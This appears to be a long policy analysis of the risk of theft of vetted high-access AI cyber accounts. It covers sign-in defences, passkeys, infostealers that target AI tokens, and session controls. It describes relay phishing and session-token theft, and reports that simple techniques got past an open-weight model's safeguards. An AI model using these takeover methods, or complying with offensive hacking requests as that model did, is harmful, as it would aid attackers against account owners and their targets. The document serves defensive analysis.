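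Unfinished patches are also valuable to an attacker, because a fix points to the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, demonstrated this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. They used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A company's private patches would give a thief similar clues, and the company's customers would not know they needed protection.

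The harm also grows with each day that the owner and the provider fail to notice the theft. Vetted status could delay detection. In OpenAI's May example, the default user who asked for an exploit received a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, while the vetted user received the exploit. A thief who made the same request from a vetted account would not trigger that notice, so there would be one less sign of the theft. Staff who looked at the account might also accept an explanation from a known security researcher that they would doubt from a stranger.

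However, a provider can refuse fewer of a user's requests while watching that user more closely, as OpenAI says it does at its most permissive level. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not store their prompts. Trusted access does not include it, but a vetted organisation may have it separately, which would leave an investigator with less to examine after a theft. OpenAI requires customers with Zero Data Retention to set up a system it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear whether vetted accounts are scrutinised more or less effectively than ordinary ones.

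### A worked example

A simple formula combines three of these factors:

**Harmful answers per takeover = requests per day × days undetected × share answered**

All the figures in this example are invented, and it assumes that every request the thief makes is harmful.

| | Default account | Elevated account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Days undetected | 5 | 10 | 2 |
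| Share answered | 2% | 60% | 30 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 30,000 | 300 |

The elevated account gives the thief 300 times as many harmful answers, mostly because the model refuses fewer requests. The shares in this example are invented, but they are at least plausible given OpenAI's completion rates for advanced hacking requests, which were 1.5% without approval and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The example uses 60% rather than 95% for the elevated account because a thief would also ask for things that the programme still blocks.

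If the elevated account in the example had the 2.0% rate that OpenAI measured for Blue access instead of 60%, it would produce 1,000 harmful answers, which is 10 times the default total rather than 300 times. The ratio would be higher for the everyday defensive tasks that Blue is meant to unlock. An estimate for a whole programme can therefore be badly wrong if it treats all vetted accounts alike.

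To compare tiers, a provider has to multiply the harm per takeover by the number of accounts and the chance that a thief takes over each one. Suppose there are a million default accounts and 1,000 elevated ones, and each has a 1% chance of takeover in a year. The default tier would produce a million harmful answers from 10,000 takeovers, and the elevated tier would produce 300,000 from ten. The default tier does more harm because it has 1,000 times as many accounts. If the chances of takeover are equal, it does more harm whenever it has over 300 times as many.

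But a provider usually pays for protection account by account. In this example, each elevated account contributes an average of 300 harmful answers a year, compared with one for each default account. Hardware keys that would be too expensive to give to a million people may be well worth buying for a thousand. If the compulsory passkeys for OpenAI's most privileged users cut the chance of takeover from 1% to 0.1%, the elevated tier's total would fall from 300,000 harmful answers a year to 30,000.

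### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats its factors as independent, but heavy use attracts attention, so a thief can keep an account longer by using it less each day. At a 60% answer rate, the formula gives 6,000 harmful answers for a thief who sends 5,000 requests a day and loses the account after two days. It gives 7,200 for one who sends 200 a day and keeps the account for 60 days. A large quota may therefore matter less than it appears, and a daily limit may do little against a thief who stays below it.

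Later answers also tend to be worth less. The first working exploit for a flaw may let an attacker into a network, while the fiftieth version adds almost nothing. If each answer were worth 0.1% less than the one before, the default account's 100 answers would be worth about 95 times as much as the first answer, and the elevated account's 30,000 would be worth about 1,000 times as much. The ratio between the value of the two accounts' answers would drop from 300 to roughly ten.

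By contrast, the ratio is higher for attacks that need several steps. Suppose an attack fails unless the model helps with three separate steps. If each request has a 2% chance of an answer, the thief has eight chances in a million of getting all three. If each has a 60% chance, the thief's chance is about 22%, or 27,000 times as high. In practice the gap would be much smaller, because a thief can reword a refused request, do a step by hand or use another model. Still, someone assembling a complicated attack probably gains more from relaxed refusals than someone who wants a thousand phishing emails.

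The figure of 300 could reasonably become 10 or several thousand, depending on the type of attack. The formula also counts a phishing email and a route into a hospital's network as one harmful answer each, and leaves out the private data a thief might read. It's much more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for forecasting damage.

### What an attacker could get anyway

A stolen account adds harm only to the extent that it gives the thief help they could not have got elsewhere. A thief may have other reasons to want a default account, but it often adds almost no harm, because most people can open one themselves and get the same refusals.

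An attacker can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The gap in cyber may be wider than the gap in general ability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put at four months in May.

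These estimates measure skill, but an attacker also needs a model that will comply with harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but SaferAI's result is consistent with it. If a closed model would refuse a request 98% of the time, an attacker may do better with a model that is half a year older and complies.

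Counting only the answers that thieves couldn't have got elsewhere changes the comparison between the invented tiers. Suppose an open-weight model could have supplied 90% of the 30,000 answers from each elevated account. Each takeover would then add 3,000 answers, and the tier's ten takeovers would add 30,000 in a year. The default tier's million harmful answers would add almost nothing, because the thieves could have got them from their own accounts. Takeovers in the elevated tier would therefore do far more harm. The 3,000 answers that each one adds are also likely to be ones that only the newest models can give, so they may be worth more than the other 27,000.

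The Zero Energy result suggests that, for now, a stolen account can still give an attacker abilities that downloadable models lack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that a newly released open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's leading model of June on three simulated networks. Neither could complete AISI's hardest network, while both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time. An attacker therefore could not download a model with Astra's level of ability in December 2026. If the gap stays near six months, downloadable models will reach that level around the middle of 2027, and a stolen account that provides only today's Astra will lose most of its advantage over them.

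AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden jump that closed models had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have done so within months. That makes a long delay before the next catch-up less likely, but one example isn't enough to be sure.

### Narrow or broad access

Fewer accounts with elevated access mean fewer opportunities for theft, and a provider can check a few dozen customers more carefully than several thousand. But each customer it turns away may be a defender who would have found and fixed a flaw. The AI companies have disagreed about how many customers should get this access.

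In April, Anthropic began by giving only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair critical software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That total does not measure how many of the flaws they had fixed by the time comparable models became available, or how many of them attackers would have found. The head start lasted about five months, since Anthropic says that GLM-5.3, which it assessed in September, has similarly strong abilities. Limiting access also did not prevent some unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

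When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it argued for giving more defenders access. It predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking ability, including open-weight ones, and offered $10 million in API credits to teams working on defence. In May it said it expected access to broaden as its methods for verifying users and monitoring misuse improved. It was also giving selected maintainers of important open-source software access to its security tools. These maintainers may look after code that thousands of companies depend on, but have no security department and would not be on a list of major corporate partners.

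*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further, arguing in June that freely available models had closed the gap and that it was no longer possible to keep attackers from powerful hacking tools. For many tasks, that is now hard to dispute. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits required no stolen account or vetting. But the leading models have improved too, and the gap still matters for Zero Energy. Restricting the newest models can delay attackers by some months, though it cannot permanently deny them these abilities.

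The companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models, and OpenAI has reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for what Fortune (2026) called a handful of partners. In the current tiers, which follow the same pattern, Blue unlocks older models and GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red.

That arrangement makes sense if the provider updates the tiers as open-weight models improve. A restriction helps most while the restricted model can do things that no downloadable model can. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, the restriction barely hinders attackers, who can use the open model, but still inconveniences defenders who prefer a supported service or cannot run a large model themselves. The provider could then widen access to the older model with little added risk and reserve its strictest checks for its newest model.

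Defenders increasingly need these tools. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations to reassess their resilience. The British government is also trying out advanced models for its own defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes a centre exploring how to use them safely across the public sector.

A provider deciding whether to approve one more defender can usefully compare the good that person would do with the expected harm from a theft. In the invented figures, an account has a 1% chance of being stolen each year and a theft would add 3,000 harmful answers, so each approval adds an average of 30 harmful answers a year. The good done by the first few hundred defenders may easily outweigh that harm, because the provider can choose people who maintain the most widely used software. Later applicants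 will probably protect fewer people, and smaller organisations may also have weaker security, which raises the chance of theft. But if better sign-in protection cut that chance to 0.1%, the average would fall to three harmful answers a year, and the provider could justify approving many more defenders.

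## Securing sign-in and account recovery

How much better sign-in reduces theft depends on the attacker. A code sent by text message stops nearly all attackers who try leaked passwords in bulk, but when Google measured these codes in 2018, they failed about a quarter of the time against attackers targeting a particular person. Attackers can also bypass the sign-in page by using the recovery process meant for owners who have lost their password or phone.

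### Reused passwords

In credential stuffing, attackers use software to try passwords leaked from one service on accounts at another. It works because people reuse passwords, so a password stolen from a shopping site can give an attacker access to a chatbot account even if the AI company has made no mistake.

In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues measured how often a stolen password also opens the victim's Google account. In the year to March 2017, the researchers, most of them at Google, gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords that had leaked from other companies and were circulating among criminals. They also obtained millions of passwords from phishing pages and a much smaller set from keyloggers, malware that records what a person types. They compared each password with the victim's current Google password, and Google forced a reset wherever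 the two matched.

| Source of the password | Share that matched the Google password | Odds of a hijacking, compared with a random Google user |
|---|---|---|
| Breach at another company | 6.9% | 11.6 times |
| Keylogger | 11.9% | 38.5 times |
| Phishing page | 24.8% | 463.4 times |

The breaches were so large that 6.9% came to nearly 52 million Google accounts. The researchers thought the rate was probably an underestimate, because some owners had changed their passwords since the breach and Google had already reset others.

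The odds in the last column cover only accounts whose current password had leaked, so differences in password reuse can't explain them. Google asks for extra proof when a login looks unusual, and phishing gave thieves more of the details they needed to make a login look normal. Of the phishing kits in the study (ready-made packages for building fake sign-in pages), 83% recorded the victim's location and 18% recorded the phone number. Passwords from breaches usually came without those details. All these figures are for Google accounts nearly ten years ago, so they are only a rough guide to the risk to AI accounts today.

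A password used nowhere else defeats credential stuffing. But a provider can't make people choose one, so many providers add a second factor. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much that helps. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells sign-in services. They studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs for a sample of sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in. The team then scaled the counts up to all business accounts with a method epidemiologists use for underreported events.

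By this estimate, attackers got into 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of accounts without it, a reduction of 99.22%. The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with multi-factor authentication stayed secure, which is less impressive than it sounds because almost 99% of accounts without it did too.

The study was not an experiment, so some of the 99.22% may be because organisations that turn on a second factor also train their staff better or watch their networks more closely. Another test in the same paper largely avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with a second factor where the password had leaked and an attacker had tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks, most of which would presumably have succeeded if the accounts had needed only a password. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time,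 and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1%.

### Phishing and relayed codes

A unique password does not protect against phishing, because the victim types the correct password into a fake page. In the simplest version, the page saves the password and a thief tries it later. Requiring a one-time code at sign-in usually stops this attack, because the thief has no valid code by then.

Some attackers get past sign-in codes by relaying them. A false sign-in page passes the victim's password straight to the genuine site, which sends a code to the victim's phone. The victim types the code into the false page, and the attacker enters it on the genuine site before it expires and gains access to the account. The genuine site can tell from the code that someone has the phone, but not which site they typed it into. Codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness.

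In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often hijackers passed Google's login challenges, which are requests for extra proof of identity. They took logins that Google had linked to hijackers and checked which challenge each one had faced and whether the hijacker had passed it. The data, from February to May 2018, covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people.

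The next table shows the share of challenges that each kind of attacker did not pass. Margins of error are in brackets where they exceed five percentage points.

| Extra proof | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Two attempts, neither successful |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
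| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

The perfect score for security keys is based on very few cases and has wide margins of error, so the argument for them depends more on how they work than on this result. The figures for bots may also overstate how well challenges stop them, because some bots only check whether a password is valid and never try to answer the challenge.

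The researchers offer several possible reasons why phone prompts did better than text messages. A prompt shows the device and location of the login, so a victim in London may notice that the request comes from another country. With text messages, an attacker can trick a phone company into transferring the victim's number, and some codes stayed valid for hours or days.

Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time in Microsoft's study but 24% of the time against the targeted attackers in Google's. The attackers' effort probably explains much of the gap, since Microsoft's sample started from leaked passwords and Google's from people someone had chosen to attack. For a vetted researcher's account, the Google figure is the better guide to the risk, although it comes from only 214 victims.

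Neither study used data from after 2022. Yubico now describes older forms of multi-factor authentication as easy to intercept or bypass. If so, codes would perform worse today than in either study. But Yubico sells security keys as an alternative, and it gives no failure rate.

### How a passkey checks the site

With a passkey, the site's address is part of the proof. When the owner registers one, the device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives the site the public key, which can only check them. Each later sign-in follows the same steps:

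1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a long random value that it will accept only once.
2. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking and looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
3. The owner approves the sign-in, for example with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch on a hardware key.
4. The device signs the challenge along with information that identifies the site.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

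A false site gets no further than step 2, because the owner has no passkey for its address. Even an owner who is fooled by the page has no code to type into it. The attacker can relay a fresh challenge from the genuine site, but this fails too, because the victim's browser looks for a passkey that matches the address of the page it is on. Even if the false site had a passkey, the signature would carry the wrong address and the genuine site would reject it. A thief who breaks into the provider's database finds only public keys, which can't sign anything.

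Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Adds Smartphone Passkeys and Custom YubiKeys for ChatGPT Account Protection* describes the private key as never leaving the user's device, which is true of hardware-backed passkeys but not of synced ones. Phone makers and password managers copy synced passkeys in encrypted form to the owner's other devices, so losing a phone is much less of a problem. Synced passkeys resist phishing just as well, but someone who takes over the account that syncs them may be able to add a new device and receive the passkey on it. To use a hardware-backed passkey, a thief needs the device itself and often its PIN.

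NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US guidance, set three levels of assurance for sign-in. At the middle level, users must sign in with two factors, and the service must offer them a phishing-resistant option. Passwords are not phishing-resistant. Rolling Thunder Security, in a summary of the guidelines, puts synced passkeys at the middle level and reserves the highest for passkeys that cannot sync. NIST wrote the rules for government systems, so AI companies can compare their own sign-in against them but are not generally required to follow them.

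A passkey adds little protection if the service still accepts a password and a text-message code, because an attacker can choose the weaker method. A passkey also does not prevent an attacker from stealing a session token after sign-in.

### Recovery by email, phone or support staff

Email is the usual way back into an account, so whoever controls the mailbox can often reset the password. Thomas and colleagues point out that a person's whole online identity may therefore depend on a single email account. Phone numbers are also vulnerable to SIM swaps, in which an attacker persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's codes. Other attackers talk a company's support staff into letting them in, which Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes as a common way to take over an account.

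In Google's data, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, compared with 4% of those that sent one by text message. Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some of the phishers had already broken into the backup mailbox, perhaps with a password from a breach. If so, a strong password on the main account would have made no difference.

| Attack | Unique password | One-time code | Sign-in by passkey only |
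|---|---|---|---|
| Credential stuffing | Stops it | Stops nearly all of it | Stops it |
| Phishing for a password to use later | No help | Stops most of it | Stops it |
| Phishing that relays a code | No help | No help | Stops it |
| Takeover of the recovery mailbox or phone number | No help | No help if the code goes to the attacker | Stops it only if the service has turned off email and text-message recovery |

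Claude users who log in with an emailed link depend on their mailbox for both sign-in and account recovery. Those who log in through Google can protect that account with a passkey or security key, because Google has adopted the same sign-in standards as OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. The same setting protects a Google user's access to Gemini. Anthropic's vetted security researchers have more to lose than most users, but if they rely on emailed links, their accounts are only as safe as their mailboxes unless Anthropic adds a check of its own.

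### Advanced Account Security

To counter these attacks, OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security on 30 April 2026. This optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts also protects Codex when the user signs in with the same account. It turns off passwords, along with sign-in codes and recovery by email or text message. Users must register at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices. Sessions are shorter, users get an email alert for each login, and OpenAI stops using their conversations to train its models.

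An owner who loses every passkey and security key can get back in with a recovery key, a secret that OpenAI provides during setup. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that each recovery key works once and that the account unlocks 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. Support staff cannot reset the password, turn the setting off or add a new sign-in method, so an attacker gains little by deceiving them.

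The recovery keys may now be the easiest credential to steal. A hardware key keeps its secret inside a device, but the owner has to save a recovery key somewhere, and malware can copy it from a notes file. A fake page could also trick a worried user into typing one in. The 48-hour wait gives the owner some time to notice, and replacing the recovery keys makes the old ones useless. Recovery keys are safer on paper, stored away from the computer and from the security keys they are meant to replace.

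If the user turns Advanced Account Security off, passwords, codes and email recovery become available again. The passkeys stay on the account, but OpenAI no longer requires them. OpenAI may ask for a secure sign-in before it turns the feature off, which should stop some thieves who have only a stolen session.

### The rules for vetted users

The vetted individuals who had to turn this setting on from 1 June could still use passkeys stored in software. On 10 August, OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it was "requiring all individual accounts in Daybreak to adopt hardware security keys" from 1 September. In an email to members, quoted in Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, OpenAI explained that their extra access can make them more attractive targets.

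In August, OpenAI's help page told individual users to have a key by 1 September, and Yubico announced on that day that the requirement had begun. OpenAI's instructions now give existing members until 1 October. Individuals also need a paid plan and must finish the security setup before starting the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, people who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but return to standard model access.

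OpenAI checks a person's government ID to help decide whether to approve them, and a hardware key then helps keep everyone else out of their account. The key must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for security keys, and must hold a passkey that nobody can copy to another device. It must also pass attestation, in which it sends OpenAI signed information about its model. OpenAI currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

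However, only one of the member's two sign-in methods has to be a hardware key. The other can be an ordinary passkey, which OpenAI lets members keep using to sign in. If a synced passkey gives the same access to the account, a thief can target the account that syncs the passkey instead of the hardware key. OpenAI's rules allow members to avoid this by registering two hardware keys and removing any synced passkeys.

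Members can lose their approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To regain it, they have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and wait for a new review. This also hinders thieves, because someone who took over a member's session and restored password sign-in to keep control of the account could lose the elevated access they were after.

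The rule gives the least protection to the accounts that could do the most harm. Individuals mostly have Blue access. Organisations with Red access follow a separate process, and could meet the June rule by attesting that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in. Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that a company manages through ChatGPT Enterprise. An individual with modest extra access may therefore face a stricter published requirement than an employee who can use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

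### Lockouts, cost and exclusion

The most serious objection to these rules is that honest owners may lose their accounts for good. OpenAI acknowledges that anyone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get back in.

Google's study gives some idea of how often people lack the right credential when they need it. Users who had already turned on two-factor authentication completed 67% of security-key challenges. Nearly everyone who tried a key succeeded, so most of the failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, some of them probably because they had left the key elsewhere. During account recovery, users passed only 7% (±6 points) of the challenges that required a printed backup code, which is similar to OpenAI's recovery keys. About a third of those who entered a code got it wrong.

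Those numbers overstate the risk of permanent loss. Google's users could often choose another method, and over 97% of the people who faced a challenge got into their accounts within a short time. OpenAI's users have fewer alternatives, but they may also take more care of a recovery key if they know that nothing else will work. Someone with years of private conversations and no enemies may be more likely to lose two keys than to attract a determined attacker, so it makes sense that OpenAI leaves the setting optional for ordinary users. A vetted member has a stronger reason to accept the risk of being locked out, because a stolen account could also harm other people.

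Privacy Guides recommends keeping at least one spare passkey or hardware key in a safe place. A spare is only useful if the same accident can't destroy both it and the original. OpenAI and Yubico sell a discounted pair in which one small key stays plugged into the laptop and the other works with phones. An owner who carries both in the same bag could lose the laptop, the phone and both keys to one thief, leaving only the recovery keys at home.

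Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects to the cost of hardware keys. Organisations have to ship keys to their staff, replace lost ones and check that each key works with the devices people use. An individual needs to buy only one hardware key, because the other sign-in method can be a free passkey. That is a small expense for a security professional on a paid plan, but it may be an obstacle for a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

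Forrester also warns that people with limited dexterity or vision may find the keys hard to use, and that the keys may be unavailable in some countries. On 1 September, Yubico (2026) extended the discounted pair to ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico. OpenAI also accepts other makers' keys, so a member doesn't need the discount to qualify. But Daybreak itself is unavailable in some regions, and researchers there can't use it even if they have a key.

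As an alternative, Forrester proposes passkeys stored in software, with a password manager to sync them and continuous checks on each user's behaviour. This would cost less and probably cause fewer lockouts. But the passkeys could be copied, which the hardware rule exists to prevent, and the password manager's account would become a target. The compromise is reasonable for ordinary accounts, since synced passkeys already defeat credential stuffing and relayed codes. For the accounts most worth attacking, the extra protection of hardware probably justifies the added expense and risk of lockouts.

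### Automated work

A security team may want a model to scan code overnight, when nobody is there to touch a security key. According to Forrester, requiring a tap for every request would stop automated work and might leave a team without access during an emergency, but if the user taps only once, a thief can steal whatever credential the software uses afterwards.

In June, OpenAI allowed members with trusted access to use GPT-5.5 in the automated pipelines that test and release code. Its current instructions let Codex run unattended with Daybreak switched on, using an API key from an approved project. A thief who copies that API key doesn't need the hardware key.

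## Limiting the use of stolen sessions

A passkey protects an account only at sign-in, so a thief who copies the session token afterwards doesn't need the passkey. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* argues that as better sign-in methods made stolen passwords less useful, the people who run infostealers began to prioritize session tokens and cookies.

The most promising defence ties a session to the computer where it began, so that a copied token soon stops working on any other computer. Google now does this for its own accounts in Chrome on Windows. For ChatGPT and Claude, the practical controls are mostly shortening sessions and requiring users to sign in again before risky changes.

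### How a stolen session works on another machine

Infostealers often arrive inside software the victim chose to install. One computer in Okta's data belonged to someone in Israel who had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Claude user who traced an infection to a pirated game. Anthropic told the users it locked out in August that the malware was general-purpose and had probably copied many other things besides their Claude session. A security researcher can therefore lose a vetted account to a thief who wasn't targeting such accounts.

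The browser saves the session token on disk so that the user is still signed in after a restart. An infostealer copies the token, along with saved passwords and other files, and sends everything to a server the criminals control. Many infostealers take between several seconds and a minute to do this, according to Sophos' *The growing threat from infostealers*, so an antivirus program that finds the malware the next morning is too late to prevent the theft.

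The operators bundle the files from each computer into a "log" and sell it. Buyers use software to search thousands of logs for particular services, and Okta found one program with an option to pick out AI accounts. The buyer then loads the token into a browser on another computer and opens the AI service. Because the token is valid, the service treats the buyer as the account's owner and doesn't ask for a second factor.

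Some services look for a session that suddenly appears in a distant country. Criminals can get around this by sending their traffic through a proxy near the victim. Okta describes browsers designed for stolen sessions that have a field for entering a proxy.

### From the browser to a coding tool

A stolen browser session can give a thief access to an account even after the session expires. Codex and Claude Code sign users in through the browser. If the service accepts an existing session during sign-in, a thief could use the stolen one to approve a coding tool on their own computer, and the tool's tokens would outlast the browser session.

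If a thief managed to create a year-long Claude Code token on the last day of a stolen 28-day web session, the token would outlast the session by about a year unless someone revoked it.

Infostealers can also copy a coding tool's access and refresh tokens from the victim's disk. Rubín notes in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that a stolen file does not guarantee lasting access, which depends on what the token permits, how long it lasts and what else the service checks. Some services replace the refresh token each time a tool uses it and cancel the old one. A thief's copy then stops working once the owner's tool has used the original, but a thief who uses the copy first may lock out the owner's tool.

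The same folders may hold prompt histories, conversations and the settings that connect the tool to databases or code repositories. Rubín, of the security software company Gen, points out that a thief can learn from these what the victim is working on and which connected systems are worth trying.

Sign-in tokens can also be taken without malware on this scale. In June, The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reported that a program made for Codex users had been sending their tokens to an outside server for a month. The program's developer said that no third party had received the data, but did not explain why the program needed the tokens.

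### Okta's count of stolen tokens

Okta's study of the 5,871 infected machines in the August Telegram release gives the most detailed count of stolen AI sessions. Okta counted the distinct sign-in tokens for each provider and checked how many had not reached their expiry date on the day of the release. The percentages in this table are calculated from these counts.

| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines with a token |
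|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 (71%) |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 (30%) |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 (7%) |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 (4%) |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 (82%) | 154 (3%) |
| Notion | 90 | 79 (88%) | 86 (1%) |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 (82%) | 34 (0.6%) |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 (0.4%) |
| Poe | 28 | 25 (89%) | 26 (0.4%) |
| Pika AI | 20 | 17 (85%) | 20 (0.3%) |

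The 7% for Anthropic includes machines whose only Claude tokens had expired. Okta does not give a separate figure for machines with an unexpired token. If each of the 164 unexpired tokens came from a different machine, the share would be about 3%.

Okta reports finding AI-related session tokens on the majority of infected machines. That result depends heavily on the 4,144 machines with Google tokens, which give access to all of Google's services, so many of the people using those machines may never have used Gemini. Microsoft and Amazon tokens are ambiguous in the same way, since an Amazon token may belong to someone who only shops there. The other seven providers in the table account for at most 750 machines, or 13%, and fewer if any machine had tokens for more than one of them.

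OpenAI is missing from the table because its tokens use an encrypted format that Okta counted separately. The researchers found 2,937 sign-in tokens in this format and attributed most of them to OpenAI, but did not report how many machines the tokens came from. The share of machines with a ChatGPT, Claude or other dedicated AI session could therefore be well above 13%.

Okta also did not report trying any of the tokens, so "unexpired" refers only to the date stored with each one. The service may have cancelled a token before that date because the owner signed out or the provider noticed the theft. Conversely, a Claude token might still work after the date in the thief's copy if the owner has kept the same session going.

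The sample also came from free logs, which Okta explains sellers release to attract subscribers. Sellers would have little reason to include their freshest and most valuable data in these, so paid logs may well contain a higher share of working sessions.

Some of the stolen information remains useful after the tokens expire. Of the 44,791 JSON web tokens in the collection, most of which were unrelated to AI, 17.7% contained a readable name, phone number or email address. A criminal could use these details to write a more convincing phishing message.

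### Malware that looks for AI accounts

Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Axios that criminals have been reselling stolen ChatGPT logins since the service became popular in late 2022 (*AI accounts become the new attack surface*, 2026). Group-IB, another security company, published one of the first counts in June 2023. It found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins in logs that criminals had traded over the previous year.

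At that stage, the malware copied every password saved in the browser, and some happened to be for ChatGPT. By March 2026, attackers were increasingly stealing sessions and the credentials of automated software as well as passwords, according to a company announcement in Security Boulevard, *SpyCloud study reveal stolen tokens, session data fuel surge* (2026). SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen identities, had seen its collection of stolen records grow by 23% in a year to 65.7 billion, but that total covers every kind of online service.

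In the summer of 2026, malware authors began writing rules specifically for AI tools. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) described a rented infostealer with a component that targets eight of these tools. Rubín found that new families were adding such rules almost every day. Many infostealers get their list of files to copy from a remote server, so the operator can target another AI tool by changing the list, without reinfecting the computers.

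WardenStealer shows how quickly this happened. Smith, in *WARDEN Stealer*, noted that when researchers first documented an advertisement for it on 24 July, the only evidence of its abilities was the seller's claims. Krejsa and Rubín, in *Warden Stealer*, reported that within a few months it had become one of the most common infostealers on the computers Gen protects. The original advertisement did not mention AI tools. Some customers appear to have added their own rules for these tools, and on 29 September the malware's developers announced that version 1.9 would collect tokens from AI coding agents.

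SpyCloud recorded more than 130,000 unique WardenStealer infections between August and early November, according to InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The number of stolen AI accounts must be smaller, because many victims would not have had any of these AI tools installed and, as Krejsa and Rubín found, only some versions of the malware looked for AI data.

*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes a similar change in Aoki, based on findings by the security company Symantec. Earlier versions stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, and the newest also searches for AI credentials. Symantec does not know who is behind Aoki, though the targeting of cryptocurrency suggests that the motive is money. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes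 et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point Research had identified malware called Aokigahara with much the same targets. The two companies may be describing the same program.

| Malware | AI tools it takes data from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | Rubín |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Rubín |
| Djinn Stealer (Mac) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Rubín |
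| Kynx | Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT desktop app, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Codeium, VS Code | Expert Insights |
| WardenStealer | Claude, Codex, Grok, Cursor | Krejsa and Rubín |
| Aoki | Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant, Kiro | Coker |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against malware. Their infection counts are hard to check, but the change in targets is well supported because several companies found it independently in different programs.

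### Choosing a session length

A shorter session gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. Okta's figures for Anthropic allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose thieves collected the 561 Claude tokens at a steady rate from people who used Claude every day, so that each token had 28 days left when the thief copied it. For 29% of them to be unexpired on 2 August, the thieves must have collected tokens over about 96 days.

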